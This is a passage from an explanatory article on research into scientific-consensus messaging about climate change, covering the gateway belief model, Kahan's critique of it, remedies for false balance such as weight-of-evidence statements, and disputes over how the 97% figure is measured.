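|---|---|---|
| Message → perceived consensus | 12.8 | 0.40 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that humans cause it | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Perceived consensus → worry | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Belief that it is happening → worry | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it → worry | 0.13 | 0.10 |
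| Belief that it is happening → support for action | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Belief that humans cause it → support for action | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Worry → support for action | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Perceived consensus → support for action, directly | Not in the model | 0.06 |

The 2015 estimates are in points on the 0–100 scales. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points, and each additional point of perceived consensus was associated with a 0.15-point increase in the belief that humans cause climate change. The 2019 estimates are in standard deviations, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

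To find the effect of the message on something further along the chain, one multiplies the links on each route and adds up the routes. For 2015 this gives:

- belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points
- belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points
- worry: 12.8 × (0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13) = 1.3 points
- support for action: 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 = 0.5 points

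The effect shrinks because every link after the first multiplies it by a small fraction. The longest route, through human causation and then worry, adds 12.8 × 0.15 × 0.13 × 0.19, or about 0.05 points of support. Van der Linden and colleagues expected the later effects to be small, since the message does not mention policy.

The false-balance climate article that Cook and colleagues tested lowered perceived consensus by 5.4 points. If the 2015 links are causal and equally strong when perceived consensus falls, then by the same arithmetic a drop of that size would lower belief in human causation by roughly 0.8 points out of 100 and support for action by roughly 0.2.

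### The larger replication

To hide the purpose of their 2019 study, van der Linden and colleagues mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that a computer had drawn the message at random from a large database. All five outcomes rose more in the message group than in the control group.

| Outcome | Rise with message | Rise in control group | Reported *d* | Difference ÷ spread of answers |
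|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100) | 16.81 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Belief that warming is happening (1–7) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Worry (1–7) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. It is lower than the reported *d* because van der Linden and colleagues seem to have divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which vary less than the answers themselves. Measured the usual way, the effects on beliefs and support are close to those in the 27-country test. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that small effects matter across a whole population, and that a *d* of 0.15 would raise public support from 50% to about 54%. The effect on support was below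 0.15 by either measure.

Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, this experiment leaves little doubt that the message itself slightly changed beliefs and support. The results fit the proposed chain less well. In the 2015 model, perceived consensus affects support only through the two beliefs and worry. In 2019, the total link between perceived consensus and support was 0.10, of which 0.06 did not pass through any of the three. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tie between perceived consensus and support, but something outside the model could also have raised both.

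### Why random assignment does not settle the middle of the chain

Random assignment makes the message group and the control group comparable, but it doesn't make people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement a lot comparable to people who raised it a little. Whatever led some people to revise their estimate more may also have led them to revise their other beliefs.

Suppose half the readers trust climate scientists. When these readers learn that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are warming the planet, they raise their estimate of agreement by 26 points. They also become 4 points more convinced of human causation because scientists they trust have said so, and would have done so whatever the percentage. The other half ignore the message. On average, perceived consensus rises by 13 points and belief by 2. Across the readers, each point of perceived consensus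 is associated with 4 ÷ 26, or 0.154, points of belief. Multiplying this by the average rise in perceived consensus gives 13 × 0.154 = 2 points, so the analysis attributes the entire effect to perceived consensus, even though it caused none of it in this example.

Comparing changes in people's answers, rather than answers given at a single point, removes some of the problem. A committed environmentalist may start with high scores on every question, but a high starting point does not by itself link one change to another. People still differ in how they react to the message, including how much they trust scientists, how closely they read and how keen they are to give the answers they think the researchers want. These differences could make several answers change together. The order of the changes is also uncertain, because participants answered all the final questions in one sitting. The message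 might convince someone first, and they might then raise their estimate of how many scientists agree.

Random measurement error has the opposite effect. A single slider question only roughly measures what a person thinks about scientific agreement, and the error weakens the measure's apparent link with everything else. The true role of perceived consensus could therefore be larger or smaller than the estimates suggest.

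In their 2019 paper, van der Linden and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that separate experiments would have to manipulate beliefs and worry to show that they increase support. The same reasoning applies to the step from perceived consensus to belief, on which the gateway idea depends.

### Kahan's critique and the reply

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, reanalysed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). His main objection was that the original paper compared the message group with the control group only on perceived consensus. For the other outcomes, it reported before-and-after averages for the two groups combined. The table compares the differences Kahan found between the groups with the values obtained by multiplying the links.

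| Outcome (0–100) | Effect from multiplying the links | Difference between the groups | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Worry | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Support for action | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.11 |

The message had significant effects on worry and on belief in human causation, but not on support or on belief that climate change is happening. Kahan also points out that the question about human causation told people to assume that climate change is happening, so somebody who denies that it is happening could give a higher answer without changing their mind.

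Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in the same issue of the journal with *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* They argue that Kahan compared only the answers given after the message and missed effects that show up when changes in answers are compared. Kahan did begin with the later answers, but he also analyzed changes, and the figures in the table above come from that analysis. They agree with the reply's results. Both find clear effects on belief in human causation and on worry. The reply's *p*-values for the other two outcomes, 0.08 and 0.05, are lower than Kahan's mainly because they come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction.

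One useful result in the reply is that 40% of the message group changed their answer on support by more than the median change, compared with 21% of the control group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Many people may have moved up slightly without shifting the average much. The result makes it harder to claim that the message had no effect on support.

They also argue that an indirect effect can exist even when the overall difference between the groups is not significant. They are right, and statisticians have largely dropped the older rule that Kahan relied on. An overall effect on support is hard to detect because people's answers vary for many other reasons. The control group also had only 115 people, so the confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of 4.7. But if the overall difference is uncertain, the case for an effect on support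 depends on the later links, which nobody randomised.

Kahan's other main criticism is that the diagram has no arrows from the message to beliefs, worry or support, so most of its numbers are correlations across the whole sample. Van der Linden and colleagues respond that they tried those arrows and removed them because they were not significant once perceived consensus was in the model. This answers the charge that they never checked, but it is weak evidence that the direct effects are zero, because with only 115 people in the control group the study could easily have missed a sizeable one. In the table above, all four measured differences are larger than the effects that run through perceived consensus, although chance could explain the gaps.

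According to the reply, Kahan also proposed an alternative in which one general feeling about climate change causes all the beliefs and the worry. Van der Linden and colleagues object that psychologists have good reason to distinguish feelings from beliefs, and that earlier research supports their own diagram. This may be a fair objection to Kahan's version, but it doesn't rule out a common cause other than a feeling, and two very different diagrams can fit the same data equally well.

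The reply also cites the 6,301-person replication, which Kahan had already dismissed as having an inflated sample designed to guarantee significance. He is right that statistical significance is little evidence of importance. But measuring a small effect properly requires a sample that large, and the replication does rebut his criticism on the narrow question of whether the message affects support.

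### Cultural identity

Kahan is better known for the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people accept or reject evidence about what experts think according to their group's values. In earlier work with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, he argued that these values shape people's perception of scientific consensus. His 2017 paper does not depend on this theory, though the reply opens with it. Van der Linden and colleagues take the theory to predict that consensus messages will drive political groups further apart, and point out that most experiments have found no such effect.

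That evidence counts against the prediction, but a person's identity could still influence their beliefs more than perceived consensus does. Van der Linden and colleagues themselves say that cultural and cognitive influences probably operate together.

Differences between the parties offer a rough test of the gateway model. In the 2015 data, the message raised Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement by 21.5 points more than it raised Democrats'. If each point of perceived consensus adds 0.15 points of belief in human causation, Republicans should also have gained about 3.2 points more on that belief. Kahan estimates that they gained 3.2 points less, but the margin of error is about 9 points either way, which is wide enough to include the predicted gain. In the 2019 experiment, conservatives again raised their estimates more than liberals did, with no reliable difference in how much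 the two groups' other beliefs changed. The expected difference was again too small for the data to confirm or rule out.

### Other tests of the chain

Many studies have found no effect beyond perceived consensus, but most were too small to count strongly against the model. Researchers who ask each person only once would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on support. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested their beer article on about 260 people. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* reports a test on medicinal cannabis in which the message changed perceived consensus, but none of the later links was significant. Landrum and Slater list several other studies that did not reproduce the model's findings.

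Even if perceived consensus does work as a gateway to other beliefs, it would be of limited use if its effects faded within months. In a study that Kahan cites, Deryugina and Shurchkov found that Americans thought it more likely that humans were causing climate change right after a consensus message, but no longer did six months later. Support for climate policies did not rise at either point.

Both sides of the dispute also cite the same paper by Bolsen and Druckman. Kahan quotes their remark that the links between perceived consensus, belief and policy views "are not from the experimental stimuli", while van der Linden and colleagues quote their conclusion that the model's "mediational predictions are supported". The statements are compatible because the links can appear in the data even if the message did not cause them.

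John Kerr and Marc Wilson have published evidence on each side. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), they found that messages about climate change and GM food raised personal agreement with scientists, and that changes in perceived consensus statistically accounted for the increase. In another study, they questioned 356 students more than once and reported that perceived consensus did not predict later belief after allowing for what each student had believed at the start. Van der Linden and Leiserowitz responded with evidence that it does, in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs*. Tests like these help to establish which change came first, but a common cause can still affect one belief earlier than the other.

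Rode, Remshard and colleagues pooled studies of the full chain in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) and concluded that highlighting scientific consensus increases support for public action. Pooling makes the estimates more precise but does not remove a bias that all the studies share, and most researchers who test the model measure perceived consensus without randomising it.

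### When misinformation lowers perceived consensus

If perceived consensus is a gateway, lowering it should weaken the beliefs it leads to. Logemann and colleagues, including van der Linden, call this the gateway (mis)belief model. They tested it with data from the two petition experiments described earlier.

In the larger experiment, the petition weakened every attitude in the chain, but people whose perceived consensus fell further did not reliably lose more belief or worry. The petition's effect on perceived consensus was −0.20, and perceived consensus was directly linked to support with a coefficient of 0.20. Their product, −0.04, is most of the total indirect effect of −0.05. The petition also had an effect of −0.09 on support that did not pass through perceived consensus, so perceived consensus accounted for only about a third of the petition's effect on support.

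The smaller experiment found no significant indirect effects, perhaps because it had few participants and all of them had already seen the accurate 97% chart.

Logemann and colleagues then pooled these experiments with a third study that had no comparison group. In the pooled data, falls in perceived consensus went with falls in belief in human causation (0.15), worry (0.10) and support (0.14), but not reliably with falls in the belief that climate change is happening. These links are similar in size to those from the consensus messages, but they are still correlations between changes, and the team had not registered its analysis in advance.

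It is unclear why the larger experiment's results did not fit the model. Logemann and colleagues suggest that its participants, of whom 48% were liberal and 24% conservative, may already have had settled views on climate change. It may also be easier to strengthen a belief in climate change than to weaken it. Or the questions may have been too coarse. Participants chose one of five categories to describe their beliefs, so somebody who became slightly less sure that humans cause climate change could have given the same answer both times.

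Whether the petition weakened the other attitudes by lowering perceived consensus is therefore as uncertain as it is for accurate messages.

### How to isolate the causal step

Researchers cannot assign a belief at random, but they can vary one piece of information that should affect only perceived consensus. Participants would all read the same sentence about what climate scientists have concluded, attributed to the same source, with only the percentage changed. Studies have found between 90% and 100% agreement among climate scientists, so the researchers would not have to invent figures. People's answers would probably change more on a less familiar subject with a wider range of genuine estimates.

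Dividing the difference in belief between the groups by their difference in perceived consensus would then give the effect of each percentage point of perceived consensus. This calculation does not depend on why some people react more than others, because it uses only the averages of randomly assigned groups. In the 2019 data, it gives a rise of about 0.12 on the seven-point human-causation scale for every 10 points of perceived consensus. That figure is causal only if the message changed belief solely by changing perceived consensus, which is doubtful when one group read about climate scientists and the other sorted words. This assumption would be much easier to accept if the groups had read sentences that differed only in one number.

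The petition allows a similar test in the other direction. Researchers could have everyone read it, then tell a random half that almost none of the signatories are climate experts, which is not a fact about the climate itself. If perceived consensus and belief in human causation recovered together, that would be good evidence for the gateway. Asking about beliefs a few days later, in what looked like a separate survey, would make it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

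The later links need separate experiments. To test whether belief leads to support for action, researchers could show a random half of participants physical evidence that humans are warming the planet, without mentioning how many scientists agree, and see whether support rises along with belief.

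## Does stating the weight of evidence undo the effect of false balance?

A weight-of-evidence statement tells the audience where most evidence and expert opinion lie, while reporting the minority view. Adding one to a news story can restore readers' perception of expert consensus after a contrarian view has reduced it, at least when they answer questions right after reading. Other remedies look weaker. Inviting five advocates of vaccination and one opponent to a mock television debate made no reliable difference, and warning viewers about false balance beforehand helped only somewhat. The benefits of accurate coverage seem to fade quickly.

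### Dunwoody's proposal and the newsroom rules

Sharon Dunwoody, who had described balance as a substitute for checking whether claims are true, proposed an alternative in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005). Journalists would find out which view most of the relevant experts hold and tell the audience. They would still quote sources accurately and report more than one view, and they would not have to decide who is right.

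Dunwoody argued that journalists use balance to mean that the truth is somewhere among the views in a story, but readers conclude that nobody knows what is true. News coverage also makes a claim look important. She cited a study of papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that papers the *New York Times* had covered received almost 75% more citations from other researchers than similar papers it had not covered. The newspaper may have been good at picking important papers, but if coverage impresses even specialists, it could easily impress readers who know nothing about the subject.

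Dunwoody's model was an article in *Science* about whether global warming could shut down the Atlantic currents that bring warm water north. The reporter, Richard Kerr, included scientists who still thought a shutdown was a major concern, but made clear that most experts expected the currents to slow rather than collapse. A weight-of-evidence statement describes expert opinion at a particular time, and she accepted that the majority view might change later.

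Some news organisations have adopted similar rules, though not necessarily because of her article. In *The Distorting Reality of 'False Balance' in the Media*, the columnist Katrina vanden Heuvel describes a report by the BBC's governing body that concluded that views on a subject like climate change do not all have the same scientific substance. NPR's ethics handbook requires journalists to acknowledge when the evidence in a controversy weighs heavily on one side. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who wrote that balance in science coverage means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

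The *New York Times* has gone further than Dunwoody proposed by stating some conclusions as its own. In the dispute over teaching intelligent design, it wrote that there is "no credible scientific challenge to the theory of evolution", according to Physics Today. On climate change, the newspaper's public editor said it had moved toward writing that "mounting evidence" points to human causes. That phrase is a rather weak description of near-unanimous agreement, because evidence can mount for years without settling a question.

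Rules like these work only if the people who book guests follow them. Despite the BBC report, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a 2018 debate on whether climate change is real.

### Statements inside news stories

Dunwoody (2014), in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism*, describes a test by her research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. American readers saw an online story about two theories of how the brain recognises faces. One theory is that a specialised region of the brain does it, and the other is that people simply improve with practice. For half the readers, the story began by saying that most scientists favoured the specialised-region theory, which was true at the time. The other half read only about the two theories.

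Readers of the statement were more likely to say that scientists believed in the specialised region, and this in turn made them more likely to believe in it themselves. Both groups read about the same two theories, so the experiment isolates the effect of the statement better than most experiments on balanced reporting isolate the effect of balance. But the step from scientists' beliefs to readers' own beliefs has the same weakness as the middle step of the gateway model, because nobody randomised what readers thought scientists believed. Also, few readers are likely to have had strong opinions about face recognition.

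*The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (Kohl, Kim and colleagues, 2016) may be the full account of the same experiment, since Dunwoody was one of the researchers. The researchers conclude that weight-of-evidence statements can reduce some of the uncertainty readers feel when a story sets a well-supported claim against a poorly supported one.

In 2015, Christopher Clarke and colleagues tested similar statements in articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. They distinguished uncertainty about what the science shows from uncertainty about whether the link exists, much as other researchers distinguish perceived consensus from personal belief. Schmid and colleagues cite this work and that of Kohl and colleagues as evidence that weight-of-evidence statements can reduce the damage from misleading newspaper articles. Also in 2015,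 Graham Dixon and colleagues found that a photograph of a group of scientists strengthened the written statement's effect.

Three climate change experiments by Imundo and Rapp test this remedy most directly. Participants who read contrarian statements perceived less expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. Those who then read a statement of the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and both their perceptions of expert agreement and their own beliefs about climate change improved. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp suggest that such statements would let journalists report fringe views without turning a settled question into a controversy.

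In *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (Northwestern University, 2022), Rapp describes three ways a two-sided report can mislead people. They may doubt that experts agree, become confused about the facts, or choose the more comforting view because somebody has said there is no need to worry. A weight-of-evidence statement addresses the doubt about whether experts agree. It may do less for readers who want to be reassured, since the reassuring quotation is still in the article.

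The improvement that Imundo and Rapp found also doesn't show whether the weight-of-evidence statement removed the effect of false balance or only outweighed it. Suppose a contrarian quotation lowers perceived consensus by 5 points, a weight-of-evidence statement raises it by 10, and neither changes the effect of the other. Readers of both would end up 5 points above where they started, but still 5 points below people who had read the statement without the quotation. This distinction matters a good deal to an editor deciding whether to quote the contrarian at all, but hardly matters to one deciding what to add to an article that already presents both sides.

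### Television debates

Schmid and colleagues tested remedies for broadcast discussions, where an editor cannot always insert a sentence about the weight of evidence. In three experiments, 101, 390 and 396 German students watched mock debates about a vaccine for a fictional disease. An opponent of vaccination demanded an impossible standard of safety and accused the health authorities of a conspiracy. In some versions, an advocate rebutted these claims, and in others the advocates stayed silent.

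Before and after the debate, the students reported their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it. In the last two experiments, they also reported their confidence in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness and in the authorities' motives. All three measures fell after the debate. The table shows how much each remedy changed that fall, in standard deviations of the change in students' answers. The figures are calculated from the published test results and assume groups of equal size.

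| Outcome | Experiment | Rebuttal | Forewarning | Five advocates against one opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 1 | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.07 |
| Attitude | 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Attitude | 3 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Intention | 1 | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.09 |
| Intention | 2 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Intention | 3 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Confidence | 2 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Confidence | 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

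Rebuttal worked best. It significantly reduced the damage on every measure except intention in the small first experiment, where the reduction narrowly missed significance. But broadcasters cannot rely on rebuttal, because an advocate may lack training or get no chance to reply.

The five-to-one panel had no statistically significant overall effects, and the published tests do not show which way the small differences went. In the first experiment, the larger majority seemed to help when an advocate delivered a rebuttal and to do harm when the advocates stayed silent. Schmid and colleagues predicted the same pattern in the next two experiments but did not find it, so it was probably a fluke.

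The forewarning was a short general explanation of false balance, presented to students as if it were part of the website showing the debate. The other students read a notice about data protection. The forewarning significantly reduced the damage on every measure except attitudes in Experiment 3. That exception is weak evidence that the forewarning failed, because the margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations either way included the benefit found in Experiment 2. Averaged across the two experiments, the benefit for attitudes was about 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.33.

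The forewarning told students that they might encounter false balance, but not whether the coming debate was an example. Schmid and colleagues think this may be why its effect was fairly small. It also means a broadcaster could use the same text for many programmes. They did not test the forewarning with a debate on which experts really are divided, where viewers who applied it would unfairly discount one side.

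The forewarning worked about as well when the advocates said nothing, even though students then heard only the opponent's arguments. This suggests that it made students more wary of the opponent, rather than correcting a belief that experts were evenly split. Schmid and colleagues had planned to test whether forewarned students saw the opponent as less expert, but they asked about expertise only after the main questions and dropped the analysis. Some students may also have guessed what answers the researchers wanted, though Schmid and colleagues consider this unlikely because other research has found such effects to be rare in survey experiments.

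### Why some remedies work better than others

Readers of a weight-of-evidence statement learn directly what most experts think, but viewers of a five-to-one panel have to infer it. They may see the extra guests as the producer's choice and draw no conclusion about the whole profession. Five to one is also a majority of only 83%, well below the near-unanimity often found among doctors or climate scientists. Schmid and colleagues doubt that the ratio was too low, because another study found that a ratio of four statements to one increased confidence in the majority's position. They had also described all the advocates as employees of the same agency, which may have made the five look like one source.

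The studies also measured different things. Imundo and Rapp asked participants how far experts agree, while Schmid and colleagues asked only about the vaccine. Consensus messages usually change how much people think experts agree much more than they change people's own beliefs, and Schmid and colleagues designed their larger experiments to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more. A five-to-one panel could therefore have made viewers think that more experts support vaccination without detectably changing their attitudes. Asking those viewers to estimate the level of expert agreement would show whether this happened.

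The order of the messages may matter too. Imundo and Rapp put the statement after the contrarian view, so it was fresh in people's minds when they answered. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people that used the opposite order. On its own, a message about the climate consensus raised perceived consensus by about 20 points, and a petition claiming that there is no consensus lowered it by 9. People who saw the message and then the petition showed no gain over the control group, although adding the two effects would predict a gain of about 11 points.

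But order cannot be the whole explanation. Cook and colleagues also put their consensus message first, and it more than offset the effect of the balanced article that followed. The petition disputes the claim that scientists agree, whereas the contrarians in that article mostly disputed the causes of warming. A reporter who quotes someone denying the consensus may therefore need to answer that denial specifically, for example by saying how few of the petition's signatories study the climate. An experiment could test this by randomly placing the same statement before or after each kind of contrarian claim. In applying the results, editors would also have to consider that many readers never reach the end of an article.

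Vividness might help because opposing quotations come from identifiable people, while the weight of evidence is usually just a number. The photograph Dixon and colleagues used also shows the faces of people in the majority. The Open Notebook's *Addressing Science-Related Misinformation and Disinformation*, a guide for science journalists, similarly recommends illustrating a well-established health claim with a group of doctors instead of one. But Harris and colleagues' silhouettes of experts had mixed results. A picture may also work just by drawing attention to the statement beside it.

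A clear and prominent statement of the weight of evidence is unlikely to fully prevent false balance from misleading readers, since opposing comments swayed Koehler's participants even when they had exact counts of expert opinion.

### How quickly the gains fade

*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, examines whether the gains from accurate coverage last. They surveyed Americans in four waves in the autumn of 2020, with 2,898 participants in the last wave. In the first wave, people read articles that reflected the scientific consensus on climate change. In the second and third, the researchers randomly assigned them to read another science article, an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, an article about the parties' disagreements over climate change, or something unrelated. The fourth wave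 had only questions.

Reading about the science made people more accurate about whether climate change is happening and whether humans cause it, and increased their support for government action. Both effects appeared among Republicans and among people who had initially rejected human-caused climate change. But The Independent's *Scientific coverage of climate crisis can change minds, but only fleetingly* reports that the effects largely disappeared in later waves of the study. Since all four waves took place in one autumn, the gains lasted a few months at most.

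Sceptical opinion pieces reversed the gains in accuracy. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022) adds that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to reject the consensus after reading one. The articles about party conflict had no measurable effect. Stories about politicians disagreeing over climate change may therefore do less harm than pieces arguing that the science is wrong.

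This experiment did not test weight-of-evidence statements or measure perceived consensus, so it cannot show how long the benefit found by Imundo and Rapp would last. Perceived consensus may last longer than belief, since most of the gain in one of the Polish vaccine experiments remained after a week. But the findings are a reason for editors to put the statement in every relevant story, as the *New York Times* had begun to do on climate change, instead of explaining the consensus once. Wood says that people need to hear accurate messages "again and again".

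Repetition also makes false claims seem truer. Jiang and colleagues found this effect the second time participants encountered climate-sceptic claims, and they write in Nieman Lab that it occurred even when participants later recognised the claims as sceptical. A weight-of-evidence statement leaves the contrarian claim in the article, where it can become familiar to readers. A rule for news reporters would also not cover opinion pages, where a sceptical column need not mention the consensus.

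### Newer tests

The 2026 experiment on the CDC's changed statement about autism came close to testing what happens when a weight-of-evidence statement is withdrawn. More than 2,900 American adults read either the old version, which reported the scientific consensus, or the new one. Those who read the new version thought vaccine side effects were more likely and felt more uncertain, Nautilus reports. The University of Erfurt's *New study* reports that mistrust also grew. The change of wording therefore matters, but without a group that read neither statement, we can't tell how much the old wording helped and how much the new wording did harm.

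*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested six messages meant to protect people from climate disinformation, including one about the scientific consensus. None had a detectable effect on belief in climate change. For the consensus message, the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.09, so any benefit was probably very small. Participants already averaged about 4 on a five-point belief scale, which left limited room for improvement. The result also doesn't show whether the message changed perceived consensus.

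However, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports that written warnings could remain effective for a month and that reminders helped to maintain the protection. Its experiments included showing people the petition immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after a warning. These warnings prepared people for a particular piece of misinformation, so the effect of the general explanation of false balance that Schmid and colleagues used might fade faster.

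Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested written rebuttals in *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*. Visitors to Skeptical Science, a website that answers common climate myths, rated a claim before and after reading the site's reply, and belief in the myths fell. The people who began with the least accurate views changed most, according to the site's *Our new research is published*. But people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, whatever they read in between. Only 6,261 of the 858,016 visitors who saw the invitation completed both surveys, and they may have been unusually open to persuasion.

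A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that accurate news can influence sceptics. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave 935 climate sceptics either one of 60 real newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated article. Reading about climate change raised sceptics' belief in its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that combined beliefs, policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07, mostly because of the change in beliefs.

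### What the statement should say

Sources give conflicting advice on wording. The FrameWorks Institute's *Six Tips* (2026), a guide to communicating science to a sceptical public, recommends against relying on phrases like "experts agree". It suggests explaining how scientists work and acknowledging uncertainty instead. A 2023 review of ways to counter vaccine misinformation, quoted in the University of Zurich's *Effective Science Communication and Countering Misinformation*, lists statements of scientific consensus and the weight of evidence among the promising approaches. But the review also found that expressing certainty without acknowledging uncertainty about a vaccine's effectiveness or risks could backfire.

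A reporter could follow both pieces of advice by giving the experts' main reason along with their conclusion and saying what they are still unsure of. For example, a story could report that nearly all climate scientists attribute recent warming to human activity because natural causes cannot explain it, but that they disagree about how fast it will continue. Corbett and Durfee's early experiment offers some support for this approach, because the paragraph that made global warming seem more certain described other Antarctic research as well as scientists' agreement. An experiment could test how much the explanation adds by giving some readers only the statement of agreement and others the same statement with the reason.

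## Who decides where the weight of evidence lies?

Reporters who state the weight of evidence usually rely on the judgment of a body that has assessed the research, such as the IPCC. This works less well when experts agree on only part of a claim or are changing their minds. It fails when the official body abandons the consensus, as the CDC did on vaccines and autism. Reporters then have to compare its conclusions with those of independent bodies and check the evidence it offers.

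### Can reporters judge the state of a field?

Even researchers disagree about how to measure a consensus. *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017) compares two well-known counts of climate paper abstracts. The historian Naomi Oreskes published the first in 2004. A team led by John Cook published the second, the source of the 97% figure, in 2013. Cook's team also recounted Oreskes's papers using its own method.

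| Count | Endorse human-caused warming | Take no position | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes (2004) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Cook's team (2013) | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| Oreskes's papers, recounted by Cook's team | 28% | 72% | 0% |

Oreskes assumed that papers about the effects of climate change, or about cutting emissions, accepted that humans cause climate change. Cook's team counted far fewer of these papers as endorsements. About 34% of the abstracts it reviewed took a position and about 33% endorsed human causation, which gives the 97% figure. Pearce and colleagues argue that counting papers to persuade the public invited scrutiny of the counting and so created new doubt. They do not say which method is better.

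This dispute matters less to a reporter than it seems to. The share of endorsements ranges from 28% to 75%, but the share of rejections, which bears on whether a dissenter should get half the story, never exceeds 1%. Some scientists who wrote neutral abstracts may have had private doubts, but *The Consensus Handbook* (Cook, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) reports that surveys asking scientists directly found 91% to 97% agreement.

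Reporters who refuse to weigh the evidence still risk misjudging a field, because giving two sides equal room also implies something about the state of the field, and that implication can be as wrong as an explicit judgment. Reporters who name the body that made an assessment and give its date at least let readers check it.

### Stretching a consensus

In 2013, President Barack Obama tweeted that 97% of scientists agree climate change is "real, man-made and dangerous". Pearce and colleagues point out that Obama added "dangerous", since Cook's team had counted only what papers said about the cause of warming. Many climate scientists do think climate change is dangerous, and the 88% who consider it a crisis, a figure used in the 27-country test, would have better supported that part of the tweet.

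*About that global warming consensus* (2017), from the John Locke Foundation, quotes a broader complaint that the policy writer Oren Cass made in *National Review*. Cass accused climate activists of citing the consensus to defend claims that go well beyond mainstream science, and then calling anyone who disagrees a denier. Cass says Cook responded by doing the same to him.

Experts do disagree on some climate questions. Pearce and colleagues note that in 2013 the IPCC gave no best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because different lines of evidence gave different answers. Scientists also disagreed about why Atlantic hurricane activity had increased. A reporter who cited the 97% in a story on either question would have hidden a real dispute. But such disputes can narrow, and in 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling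 of carbon dioxide.

This objection is a reason to state the consensus precisely rather than leave it out. "Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet" is accurate, while "the science is settled" leaves unclear which findings are meant.

### Does talk of consensus crowd out policy?

Pearce and colleagues mainly object that campaigners spend too much effort on a basic fact and too little on what to do about it. They argue that scientific agreement often has little influence on policy. Expectations were low before the negotiations that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-destroying CFCs, even though people were already claiming a scientific consensus on long-term ozone loss. They say the politics changed because the Antarctic ozone hole was unexpectedly discovered and because large chemical companies and the European Community reversed their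 positions. They also mention Rick Perry, who as governor promoted wind power in Texas without accepting the consensus on climate change.

Cook replied and, with four other researchers, summarised the reply in *Why the 97% climate consensus is important* (dana1981 and Cook, 2017), a post on the Skeptical Science website. They argue that there is no need to choose between discussing the consensus and discussing policy, since people who accept that a problem exists can move on to solving it. They also consider it unethical to withhold information about the consensus. They write that only 58% of Americans understood that global warming is caused mostly by humans, and only 13% knew that more than 90% of climate scientists agree on this.

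In *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) drew the opposite conclusion from the same 13%. In 2017, 69% of registered voters wanted the United States to take part in the Paris climate agreement, so most supporters had reached that view without knowing how far scientists agree. But a survey cannot show how many more people would have supported the agreement if they had known. Experiments on consensus messages are better evidence. The messages slightly strengthen belief in human-caused warming, as Cook argues, but they hardly change support for policy, which Pearce and colleagues care about most.

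The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Pearce and colleagues accept that the consensus is sometimes worth stating. In their handbook, Cook and colleagues call debates about climate solutions worthwhile and object only to debates about established science. A campaign that spends years on one number is also quite different from a news story that mentions the number in one sentence. If the story already quotes somebody who denies the consensus, that sentence doesn't displace a discussion of policy.

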